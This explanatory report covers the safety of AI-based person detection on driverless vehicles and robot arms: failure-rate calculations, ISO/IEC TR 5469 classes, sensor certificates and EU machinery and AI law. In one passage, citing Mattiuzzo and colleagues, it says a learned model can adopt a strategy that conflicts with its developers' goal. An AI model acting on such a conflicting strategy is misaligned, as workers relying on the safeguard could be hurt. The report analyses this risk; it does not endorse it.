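Safety measures that don't rely on detecting people add time. A speed cap in an area where people may be present slows every trip, and Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* describes it as current practice to apply such limits even when nobody is there. This gives operators a commercial reason to prefer sensors that slow the vehicle only when someone is near.

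Zhang and colleagues simulated this trade-off in a warehouse with 15 robots and 9 workers. The robots slowed from 1 to 0.5 m/s whenever a worker, obstacle or other robot came within a set distance. The researchers scored safety by how close an approaching robot came to the worst-placed worker. The slowing distance with the best safety score was 3 metres when orders arrived every 50 seconds and 4.5 metres when they arrived every 15 seconds. For productivity alone, the best distance was 1 metre in both cases.

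In the quiet period, a slowing distance of 3 metres was both safer and more productive than one of 4.5 metres, perhaps because slow robots spend longer near workers. The researchers propose a simulation that runs alongside the warehouse so that engineers can adjust the slowing distance as conditions change. That seems reasonable for an extra precaution, but the field that triggers an emergency stop must never be shorter than the stopping distance, however many orders are waiting.

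In a trial published in May 2026, Howey and colleagues tested how workers react to an approaching vehicle. Ten assembly and logistics employees of Still, a forklift maker in Hamburg, stood in place while a modified order-picking truck drove towards them and swerved around them. The truck approached at up to 1.6 m/s, slowed to 0.8 m/s and flashed an amber light before turning. The workers squeezed a trigger whenever they felt threatened, which happened in 75% of the real-world runs with the closest pass, 50% with the middle one and 20% with the widest. They preferred a passing distance of 1.5 to 2 metres, measured to the centre of the vehicle, so the actual gap was smaller.

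The researchers call these findings indicative because the sample was small. The truck also followed a programmed manoeuvre, and the workers were not walking or busy with a task. Most importantly, the trial measured how safe people felt. Neither the trial nor the warehouse simulation recorded accidents, so they cannot show whether vehicles that choose their own routes injure more people than vehicles on fixed routes.

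### How far ISO's conclusion reaches

ISO concludes in its report that the method in ISO 12100 can "completely" address the risks of AI in machinery, as long as the manufacturer specifies the intended use and the limits. This conclusion is limited by the report's scope, which excludes AI designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects and AI inside safety systems, such as safety-related sensors.

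This leaves a learned route planner that conventional safety systems keep within limits. The conclusion is sound in principle for this arrangement, because engineers do not need to predict the route if every route inside the boundary is acceptable at every permitted speed. ISO does not show that this condition holds in its example. The table gives the same assessment of residual risk for both vehicles, without a calculation.

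The conclusion also depends on what enforces the limits. The speed limit is easier to enforce, because a separate overspeed detector can stop the vehicle whatever speed the planner requests. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the current ISO 3691-4, has a clause on overspeed detection. The boundary is harder to enforce because the vehicle must locate itself accurately and steer correctly. TÜV Rheinland lists the lack of any performance level for steering among the limitations of the standard's 2020 edition. If the vehicle's position estimate is off by two metres, it can cross the boundary while its map still shows it inside. A solid barrier along the boundary would prevent this, but that would again be a guard, placed further from the vehicle.

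ISO/TR 22100-5 lists a change of route as one way to protect a person whom the sensors have detected, but if the learned planner makes that change, the planner becomes part of a safety function, which the report's scope excludes. Stopping the vehicle instead avoids this problem. The autonomous construction-site forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) stops when it detects an obstacle and does not plan a way around it. It detects obstacles by grouping nearby points in a three-dimensional scan into objects, without first having to recognise what they are. A manufacturer that used a learned person detector instead would have to prove separately that the detector was reliable enough, and ISO/TR 22100-5 offers no method for doing so.

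The next edition of ISO 3691-4 may not close this gap. ISO registered the draft in April 2026 (ISO's *Industrial trucks*, 2026). The draft applies to trucks at any level of autonomy, but it does not cover significant hazards from "self-evolving behaviour or logic", with artificial intelligence as the example (*Industrial trucks*, 2026, from DIN, the German standards body). A planner that keeps learning in service clearly falls under this exclusion. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that developers train once and then leave unchanged, since its logic no longer evolves but it is still AI.

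The draft also applies only where people have specific training, instruction or awareness. Its technical requirements therefore depend on an organisational measure already being in place, but a visiting lorry driver who enters the loading area may not have had any instruction. The public enquiry on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, according to DIN, so the wording could still change.

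## Cameras that stop a robot when they recognise a person

Robot arms in factories usually work behind fences, because a fast arm can injure anyone within reach. A camera with a learned person detector could replace the fence. In Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a German research project, the arm runs at full speed while nobody is near, slows when a person enters a middle zone and stops when a person enters the inner one. The arm keeps its speed when a driverless vehicle passes. A light curtain cannot do this, because anything that breaks a beam stops the machine. Such cameras are outside the scope of ISO/TR 22100-5 because the learned component is part of the safety function.

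### From image to stop

The camera sends the computer an image as a grid of numbers. A neural network, a model whose internal values developers have fitted to labelled images, turns the grid into a score for the presence of a person, such as 0.83. If the score is above a threshold, a controller cuts the power to the robot's arm and applies the brakes.

*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) describes a camera-based prototype for a gate that should admit only authorised people to a hazardous area. The paper treats admitting an unauthorised person as a dangerous error, whereas refusing an authorised one is only a nuisance. The best version classified 97% of cases correctly, with a small group of people and a fixed camera.

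The dangerous error is missing a person. A lower detection threshold misses fewer people but also stops the robot more often for harmless objects, such as coats on hooks. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) discusses an extreme case, a laboratory test with one participant that had no missed dangers but 65% false-positive frames. Both results were largely due to the stop rule, which used only the person's sideways distance and ignored the distance ahead, so the lack of missed dangers was not evidence of a good sensor. The paper also notes that no stop rule can react to a person the detector never sees, and it recommends counting missed dangers as events as well as frame by frame.

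### One failure in a million hours

SIL 2 and PL d both require fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or one in 114 years of continuous running. SIL 1 allows up to ten times as many. These limits apply to the whole chain of detection, evaluation and reaction. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a Siemens calculation for an ordinary emergency stop, in which the evaluation electronics account for 0.005 dangerous failures per million hours. Electronics of that quality would use half a percent of the PL d allowance, leaving the rest for the camera, the network and the brakes.

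The allowance is still very small when converted into images. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) gives the conversion for a system that repeatedly predicts where a person's body will be:

PFH = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

PFH is the rate of dangerous failures per hour and N is the number of checks per hour. P(F) is the probability that a prediction is wrong, and P(D | F) is the probability that the robot then hits the person. Suppose the system makes ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1 wrong prediction in 100 leads to contact. To stay below one dangerous failure per million hours, it must make fewer than one wrong prediction per 360 million checks.

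The paper estimates P(F) from recorded test movements and P(D | F) by placing the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot. It acknowledges that even a sufficiently low rate does not by itself qualify the system for a performance level, because the standards also set requirements for the system's structure, self-tests and software.

### Why the usual proof breaks down

Engineers calculate the failure rate of a conventional sensor from the failure rates of its parts. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for the ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor made by the Norwegian company Sonair, lists 2,951 dangerous failures per billion hours. The sensor's diagnostics detect 2,801 of them, leaving 150 undetected. This calculation excludes software errors. The standards treat these as systematic faults, which recur whenever the same conditions recur, and control them through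 rules for specifying, writing and testing the code.

Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, argue that this division no longer works for most machine learning. They write for KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, and BAuA, the federal institute for occupational safety. A model can learn a strategy that conflicts with its developers' goal, or fail on an input unlike its training data, even when nobody has made a programming error. A camera could therefore miss a crouching worker even if its hardware is intact and its code is correct, and the parts calculation would not include that miss.

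*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists the assumptions of traditional safety engineering: a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour that engineers can test, a well-defined setting, and a complete and correct specification before operation begins. The lack of a specification is probably the hardest problem for a person detector, because developers use machine learning when they cannot write down what a person looks like from every angle, in every posture and in any clothing. Determinism is less of a problem, because a network that has stopped learning normally gives the same output for the same image. However, a camera never records exactly the same image of a worker twice.

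**The Fraunhofer test.** In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed the PROTECT detector. They wrote a structured list of operating conditions in place of a specification, then collected images to cover those conditions. One entry limits walking speed to 1.6 metres a second and the speed of arms and legs to 2 metres a second. Three ceiling cameras watch the robot from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera can be visible to another.

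Their test set contained 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled appearances of people, and the network missed 1,897 (25%) of these appearances. The researchers deliberately included hard cases, such as people who were partly hidden or fully covered, so the miss rate in ordinary work would presumably be lower. The figure also counts appearances in individual images, and a person missed in one camera's image may still be visible in another's.

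The target was PL b, which allows fewer than 10 dangerous failures per million hours and is two levels below PL d. To reach it, the researchers propose combining successive frames. If the network misses a person in 25.18% of frames, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the same person nine times in a row is:

0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004

This probability is below 0.00001, but it applies to one group of nine frames, whereas the PL b limit is 0.00001 per hour. If people approach the arm 50 times an hour and the system gets nine frames each time, it would miss about 0.0002 people an hour, twenty times the limit. Not every missed person would be hit, so the true danger is lower, but the calculation still needs the number of approaches, which it leaves out.

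The larger problem is the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. Kurzidem and colleagues state clearly that their argument depends on it, but they also report findings that contradict it. The network tended to miss people who were hidden by what they carried, bent down to tie a shoe, or wore unusual clothing such as a fire-protection suit. A worker who bends down for ten seconds is in nearly the same pose in every frame. If all misses persisted in this way, nine frames would be no better than one, and the system would still miss 25% of appearances.

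Combining frames also takes time. At ten frames a second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds. In that time, a worker at the study's maximum walking speed covers 1.4 metres, and the designer has to add this distance to the stopping distance.

### How much testing a claim needs

One way around the missing specification is to treat the detector as a black box and count its failures. If it misses a person with probability p, and n demands are independent, the probability of seeing no miss at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true value is below p, a tester needs enough demands to make that probability 5% or less:

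(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 demands without a failure. Similarly, supporting a claim of less than one dangerous failure per million hours requires about 3 million hours without one, which is almost three and a half years for a hundred identical robot cells running day and night. If the detector fails once in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

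The hours count only if people enter the cells in roughly the postures, clothing and lighting of later use. If an arm fails to stop for a passing worker, the system has no record of the failure, so a second means of detection has to run alongside it. After retraining, the accumulated hours no longer fully apply, because the new model may fail where the old one did not.

The number of camera frames is a poor measure of the number of demands, meaning occasions when the system must recognise a person and stop the robot. Three thousand frames of one worker walking across a room may count as only one demand, because whatever makes the worker hard to recognise probably lasts for the whole walk.

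### The scheme in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO and IEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, published the technical report TR 5469 in 2024 to help developers decide when AI can be part of a safety function. The report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged, classifies uses of AI by usage level, which describes what the AI does, and by technology class, which describes how well engineers can show that the AI has the necessary safety properties. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

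| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions | A network stops the arm |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A network checks the camera lens for dirt |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates the stop rule |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool sorts test images |
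| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network slows the arm early, so a laser scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A network counts parcels on its own computer |

In Class I, existing functional-safety standards are enough. In Class II, they cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods to fill the gap. In Class III, no known methods can fill it. A single product may combine several classes. The report places the software libraries that a neural network runs on in Class I, because reviewers can check them like other code, and describes deep-learning models as more likely to fall into Class II or III.

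A person detector that stops a robot is at level A1, the most demanding. The scheme does not specify which class a given detector belongs to. If it is in Class II, a developer can justify its use with additional verification and testing. If it is in Class III, no sufficient method is known, according to the report, at any level except D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning during operation.

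The scheme covers only the second step of the hierarchy. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists the three steps in order as design, safeguards and information for users. It assigns safety functions to the second step and states that it offers no methodology for AI in the first or third. It therefore gives no method for a learned controller meant to make a robot inherently gentle, or for a camera that reminds workers to wear helmets. Some functional-safety standards forbid AI altogether, according to the same report.

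The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements. Part 1, which contains the requirements, was registered in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, but the draft can still change. That week, Kurzidem and colleagues called the specification the most promising of the upcoming standards but said that developers could not use it yet. BSI, the British standards body, expects it to apply to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning.

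A separate specification, IEC TS 62998-1, covers sensors that protect people. According to BSI, its scope includes telling people apart from other objects, as the Fraunhofer camera does. It defines performance classes for these sensors, but the classes build on existing functional-safety standards, so the problem of proof remains.

### Monitors, diverse detectors and fallbacks

TR 5469 also describes architectures that depend less on a single learned model. In one, a conventional supervision function keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits whatever the model does. This works well for a route planner, because a separate device can check the vehicle's speed. Mattiuzzo and colleagues similarly accept a vehicle whose learned software chooses the route while conventional sensors and conventionally programmed speed control prevent collisions. If an opaque model that keeps learning also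 adjusts the speed, they consider the vehicle incompatible with the EU's Machinery Directive, because nobody can assess the risk by proven methods.

A monitor for a person detector is harder to build. To catch a person the network has missed, the monitor has to detect that person itself, and if it can do so reliably, the network is no longer needed for safety. The network can still be useful for productivity. It could, for example, slow the arm smoothly when it recognises a worker two metres away, while a certified scanner stops the arm if anything comes within one metre. If the network missed a worker, the arm would then stop abruptly instead of injuring them, provided that the scanner's field covers the full stopping distance. Knut Sandven, Sonair's chief executive, recommends this separation in Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*.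 His company sells the conventional sensor, but the argument is sound. The drawback is that the scanner also stops the arm for every vehicle that comes too close.

**Redundancy with diversity.** Using several detectors helps only to the extent that they fail on different occasions. Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif tested this in *KoARob* at the University of Augsburg, with a robot that lifts returned parcels from a pallet onto a table, where a worker opens and sorts them. Five stereo cameras watch the worker. Three neural networks with different designs locate 13 points on the body, such as the wrists, hips and head, and the software places a safety zone around each, with a larger zone around the head than around the hands. The robot stops when its own space overlaps a zone or when a module stops sending data.

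The researchers labelled 1,100 images of 10 people doing this work.

| Network | People found | Body points located to within 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| VoxelKeypointFusion | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| PlaneSweepPosePlus | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| SimpleDepthPose | 100% | 97.9% |

No single network located every body point, so the researchers tried two ways of combining the networks. The first stops the robot whenever the networks' results differ on the number of people or the position of their joints. This method located every point to within 45 centimetres but stopped the robot in 21% of the images. The second protects every position detected by any network. It located every point to within 30 centimetres, but about 12% of the protected points were more than half a metre from any real one, so the robot would avoid places where nobody was.

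Bermuth and colleagues describe the absence of misses in 1,100 images as 100% reliability over a short time. They labelled ten images for each second of footage, so the test covers less than two minutes. Even if every image were an independent demand, this result would only show a miss rate below about 0.3%, and successive images of the same person are far from independent.

The researchers place their system in category B, the most basic structure in ISO 13849, with tests that detect less than 60% of dangerous failures. They say that they would still have to show at least three years between dangerous failures. Three years would not be enough for their own risk assessment. One failure in three years is 38 per million hours, and the assessment requires PL b, with fewer than 10, for a collision with a worker during normal movement. It requires PL d for a robot that leaves its workspace or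 moves too fast because of an error.

The networks also share their cameras. If a stack of parcels hides the worker's feet from all five cameras, a different network design cannot directly recover the missing view. The ankles had some of the largest errors in the Augsburg test, which the researchers attribute to occlusion, and they suggest adding cameras. If two detectors each miss 1 person in 100 and fail independently, both will miss the same person about 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each detector's misses come from something that makes both fail, they will both miss about 1 person in 1,000, and improving the networks won't reduce those shared misses.

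The Fraunhofer system uses a different kind of diversity by running a conventional motion detector alongside the network. The motion detector can still detect a moving worker in a fire-protection suit if the network does not recognise them as a person. But both detectors may miss someone who crouches motionless or lies unconscious. The motion detector also reacts to the driverless vehicles that the network is meant to ignore, and if every movement stops the arm, the system loses its main advantage over a light curtain. Kurzidem and colleagues do not report how often the combination misses people or stops for vehicles.

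**Switching to a fallback.** Another architecture monitors the learned component for signs that it has become unreliable, then hands control to something simpler. A robot arm has an easy fallback because it can usually stop, as the Augsburg system does when its networks disagree. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a monitor that tries to predict when an object detector is missing a safety-critical object. The paper describes the monitor as an additional layer that can itself miss failures. If a detector misses 1 person in 100 and the monitor catches 90% of those misses, the combined system misses 1 in 1,000. The 90% figure also needs proof, again on cases that nobody could fully specify.

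Some learned monitors avoid this difficulty. Mattiuzzo and colleagues give the example of a die-casting plant in which a decision tree, a model that can be read as a series of yes-or-no questions, detects faulty sensors and triggers a stop. Developers trained the tree once and left it unchanged. Engineers can verify it with recognised methods, so the plant can do without some of its other redundancy. However, a decision tree that reads temperatures is much simpler than a network that recognises people.

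### Sensors with certificates

In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the Czech company Invanta announced that its NeuraSafe camera had achieved SIL 1 under EN 61508, the first sensor of its kind in the world to do so. The camera stops a machine, or prevents it from starting, when the software detects a person in a critical zone. The announcement doesn't name the certifier or give a certificate number. Technický týdeník, a Czech engineering paper, attributes the certification to TÜV, a name that several inspection companies share. The public evidence for the certification is the company's claim and this press report, and neither gives a failure rate or explains how the assessor dealt with people the camera fails to detect.

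The evidence for conventional sensors is better. The certificate for Sonair's ADAR, dated 29 June 2026, lists the assessor, the hardware and software versions, the standards and the assessment reports. It certifies ADAR to SIL 2 and PL d. TÜV IT, the Italian TÜV company, certifies a Leuze LBK sensor to the same levels, on the condition that it is correctly positioned, installed and validated. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the SR-1, a robot system that works without a fence, has a PL d rating and a rate of 0.173 dangerous failures per million hours.

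The ADAR's safety function is to detect people, body parts or objects above a certain size in a protected zone. It does not have to recognise people, so a cardboard box of that size will trigger it too. This makes the function much easier to specify and test than person recognition. An assessor can measure the smallest object that the sensor detects at each distance, but has no comparable measure of how recognisable a person must be for a camera to detect them.

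Even if Invanta describes the NeuraSafe certificate accurately, SIL 1 is one level below the usual requirement. Bermuth and colleagues explain that ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, requires PL d unless a detailed risk assessment justifies a lower level. The camera could be used alone where a collision would be minor, or together with other safeguards. In the European Union, some learned safety components will also need an assessment by an independent body.

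### Does the camera outrank a fence or a procedure?

The camera is a technical measure if measures are classified by what a person must do at the moment of danger, because it stops the arm whether or not the worker is alert. It therefore formally ranks above a rule that workers switch the robot off before entering. People disagree about whether it keeps that rank when nobody can verify that it works.

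Mattiuzzo and colleagues argue against counting a learning camera as a safeguard. European law requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines. If nobody can assess how often a safeguard fails, the manufacturer cannot know how much risk remains and has no basis for counting the safeguard. They recognise that nuclear and aviation engineers have long relied on structured arguments from strong circumstantial evidence, and that AI developers could do the same. But they think someone must first show that the criteria for such arguments are complete and reliable. Until then, they would accept a learning camera only as an extra warning on a machine that is already adequately guarded.

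People fail to follow a procedure for different reasons and at different times, but a camera model that fails to recognise people in fire-protection suits has the same flaw in every factory that bought it. Workers who have seen the arm stop a hundred times will probably rely on it to stop the next time too.

The case for the camera is that the procedure of switching off the arm is also unverified, and is known to be weak. In layer-of-protection analysis, the lowest failure probability normally assigned to a trained operator is 0.1. A site can show with 95% confidence that a camera misses fewer than 1 person in 10 after only 29 independent demands without a miss, and fewer than 1 in 100 after 299. Suppose workers enter a robot cell 1,000 times a year to clear jams. If they forget to switch off the arm 1 time in 10, they meet a live robot 100 times a year. With a camera that misses 1 person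 in 100, there would be 10 such encounters even if nobody ever switched off the arm.

This argument seems right to the extent that the tests resemble the work. Testing a camera on twenty-nine upright volunteers in T-shirts would show very little about whether it would recognise a worker on hands and knees under a conveyor. But a site can test the postures and clothing that occur in its own cell and control some of them. Bermuth and colleagues point out that the employer can influence what workers wear and the developer can choose the lighting and camera positions. A camera tested in this way should rank above the procedure, although it would still be far from PL d. The site should also keep the procedure, because it may work when the camera fails.

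A fence is a stronger alternative because it does not have to recognise anyone, but its gate is a weak point. Technický týdeník reports that technicians in many plants remove one half of the gate's lock and fix it permanently to the other half, so the fence looks locked while the machine runs with people inside. Sometimes a worker leaves the cell and locks the gate without noticing a colleague inside. The article presents the camera as safer than a fence for these reasons, and adds that water drops and passing trolleys can trigger light curtains and stop production.

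If technicians bypass the interlock on 5% of entries and a camera misses 1% of people, the camera protects more entries. However, a supervisor can find a bypassed interlock by testing whether the machine still runs with the gate open, while no test that simple shows which postures a network will miss. A key that workers carry into the cell also prevents a restart with someone inside. Technicians who bypass an interlock because it slows them down would also have a motive to disable a camera that stops the arm for no visible reason, as the stricter Augsburg system would in up to a fifth of images. Where a fence is practicable, the camera is more useful inside it, to keep the robot from starting while someone is still there.

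## European law on machines with AI safety functions

European law allows a manufacturer to use a camera instead of a fence to protect people from a robot arm. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires guards around transmission parts such as belts and gears. For the moving parts that do the work, it accepts a fixed guard, an interlocked guard, a protective device or a combination, depending on the risk. It applies from 20 January 2027, and Directive 2006/42/EC remains in force until then.

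The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that protect people from machinery. Under an amendment of July 2026, these requirements are to apply to machinery only indirectly, through the Machinery Regulation. Framework Directive 89/391/EEC sets the duties of employers who use the machinery.

In Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes a hypothetical accident that all three laws are meant to prevent. A forklift driver has learned to operate a truck that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes. The system does not recognise the person, and the driver brakes by hand metres before impact. The driver is not told why the system failed, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

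### The order of measures in three laws

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation has the same three steps as ISO 12100 and requires manufacturers to take them "in the order given". The first is inherently safe design, which for the forklift could mean a lower top speed or a mast that does not block the driver's view. The second is to add protective measures, such as automatic braking. The third is to inform users of the risks that remain because of shortcomings in the protective measures, and to state any need for training or protective equipment.

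Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets out a similar sequence for providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current wording. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". For risks that they cannot eliminate, they must add mitigation and control measures "where appropriate". They must also give information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the organisations that use the system.

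Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets a looser hierarchy of controls than ISO 12100. It requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training that they can expect of the deployer. A provider of an AI braking system for forklifts might therefore argue that trained drivers justify a higher rate of missed detections. ISO 12100 rules this out where a better design or safeguard is practicable, but Article 9 does not clearly do so. Article 9(3) also limits the provider's duty to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, and so lists information alongside design. The main limit is that the remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, but the article does not define "acceptable".

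The Framework Directive sets out nine general principles of prevention for employers. In the summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, the first three are avoiding risks, evaluating those that remain and combating them at source. The last two are putting collective protection before individual protection and giving workers appropriate instructions. Northern Ireland has copied the list into its regulations as *General Principles of Prevention*.

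| | Machinery Regulation, Annex III | AI Act, Article 9(5) | Framework Directive, Article 6(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Manufacturer | Provider | Employer |
| First | Eliminate hazards or minimise risks by design | Eliminate or reduce risks by design and development | Avoid risks and combat them at source |
| Then | Necessary protective measures | Mitigation and control measures, where appropriate | Collective before individual protection |
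| Last | Information, training, protective equipment | Information and, where appropriate, training | Instructions to workers |
| Before relying on information or training | Complete the first two steps | Do what is technically feasible in the design and bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | No explicit condition |

The directive's list puts instructions last but does not require employers to exhaust technical measures first. It also gives priority to collective protection, but collective measures need not be technical. A one-way system for pedestrians in the warehouse is collective because it protects everyone who uses the aisle, but it works only if people follow it.

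The Machinery Regulation always requires an independent body to assess some categories of machine. The European Commission can add a category with a serious inherent risk to that list if residual risks keep causing similar serious accidents. These residual risks include those that manufacturers say training or protective equipment, the last step of the hierarchy, could reduce. Repeated accidents can therefore count as evidence that this step is not working.

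### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Before putting a system on the market, the provider must build oversight measures into it where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. That person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

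An oversight measure built into the equipment is not a technical measure if somebody still has to act once the danger is present. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Oversight measure for an AI system | Who implements it | What a person must do in danger | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen showing whom the camera has detected | Provider | Notice that someone is missing and stop the machine | Organisational |
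| Stop button | Provider | Press it | Organisational |
| Automatic stop when the camera image degrades, with restart by a person | Provider | Nothing | Technical |
| Trained supervisor on every shift | Deployer | Watch and intervene | Organisational |

Most human oversight therefore belongs at the organisational level, even when the provider supplies good equipment for it. Article 14 partly supports this ranking, because it describes oversight as especially relevant to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, but it does not state that oversight must come after design measures.

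The Machinery Regulation is clearer, calling emergency stop devices a backup to other safeguards and "not a substitute for them". It also requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. A design that relies on a worker watching a robot all day in case its camera fails to detect someone would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

The forklift driver is limited by time instead. At 3 metres a second, a truck reaches a person 6 metres ahead in two seconds, whereas Bridges and colleagues normally credit a chemical-plant operator's response only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to respond. The driver's quick reaction saved a colleague, but a manufacturer should not rely on such reactions in a risk assessment.

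### Rules for learned safety components

The Machinery Regulation has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. These limits resemble those in ISO's example of a warehouse vehicle that chooses its own route inside a fixed boundary.

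A further rule for control systems in general prohibits the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. For example, a braking system could learn to brake more smoothly, but not to ignore figures at the edge of its field of view because they had usually turned out to be boxes.

The machine must also be able to record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must be available for one year. This answers part of ETUC's complaint about the missing record. However, the Regulation requires these records only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and it gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see them.

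**Independent assessment.** Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists 25 categories of product. An independent body must always assess products in the six categories in Part A. Manufacturers can assess their own products in the 19 categories in Part B if they follow a harmonised standard (a European standard that the law recognises for this purpose) that covers the relevant requirements.

| Product | Where it appears | Who assesses it |
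|---|---|---|
| Safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning | Part A | Always an independent body |
| Machine with such a system built in | Part A, for that system only | Always an independent body |
| Other device for detecting people, such as a light curtain | Part B | The manufacturer, if a harmonised standard covers it |
| Ordinary forklift without a self-evolving safety system | Not listed | The manufacturer |

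The criteria for Part A help to explain why it includes learned components. Besides posing a serious inherent risk, a category must meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology. Both conditions apply to a camera that recognises people. However, an independent assessor finds it as hard as the manufacturer does to prove how often the camera will miss someone.

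The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving behaviour". As with the draft of ISO 3691-4, it is therefore unclear whether frozen models, which developers train once and then leave unchanged, are covered. One reason to include them is that the lists in Annex I refer to "machine learning approaches".

For a camera with a frozen AI model, sold as a separate safety component, it may not matter much yet whether Part A or Part B applies. If the camera is not in Part A, it probably falls under the Part B entry for devices that detect people. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, writes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that harmonised standards addressing AI under the Regulation are not yet available. Without a suitable standard, the manufacturer needs an independent assessment even under Part B.

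The choice matters more when a truck maker builds the camera into its own forklift. If a frozen model counts as self-evolving, the braking system is in Part A of Annex I. If it does not, the maker can assess the whole truck itself, because Annex I does not list ordinary forklifts.

### What changed on 27 July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Negotiators reached a political agreement in May 2026, the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

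Annex I of the AI Act lists European product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act's full requirements for high-risk systems apply alongside the product law. For products under Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, such as the classification rule and an article on testing in real-world conditions. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

In return, the Commission has to write the AI requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given by an existing law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the relevant articles. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament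 or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the period.

The list of provisions to transfer leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires deployers, among other things, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The delegated acts will therefore cover the manufacturer's part of Article 14, but the AI Act's matching duty on employers will not apply to machinery. Employers keep their general duties under the Framework Directive, which do not mention the oversight of AI.

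| Period | Machinery law | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | Directive 2006/42/EC | Not binding on machinery |
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including the rules on self-evolving behaviour | Not binding on machinery; manufacturers may use AI Act standards |
| By 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation with added AI requirements | Binding through Annex III |

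Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can remain on sale afterwards.

In the meantime, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards under the AI Act can benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its AI system meets the Annex III requirements for high-risk AI. This presumption covers very little for now, because Annex III will not contain most of those requirements until the delegated acts add them. EUROGIP points out that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full.

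### The dispute over double regulation

The European Union's legislators justified the move by saying that applying both laws to machinery could create overlaps. They also wanted to simplify the rules while keeping protection consistent with the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, where the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) reports that industry has received the change well. Businesses at two meetings in Belfast had said their main concern was the complexity of complying with both laws. The assessment includes a memorandum from the British government, which expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk at present.

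There is a reasonable practical argument for a single set of requirements written for machinery, which should be easier to use, especially for a small company. Otherwise, the maker of a camera that stops a robot would have to read two sets of requirements, written in different terms, and work out how each applies when the camera fails to detect a person.

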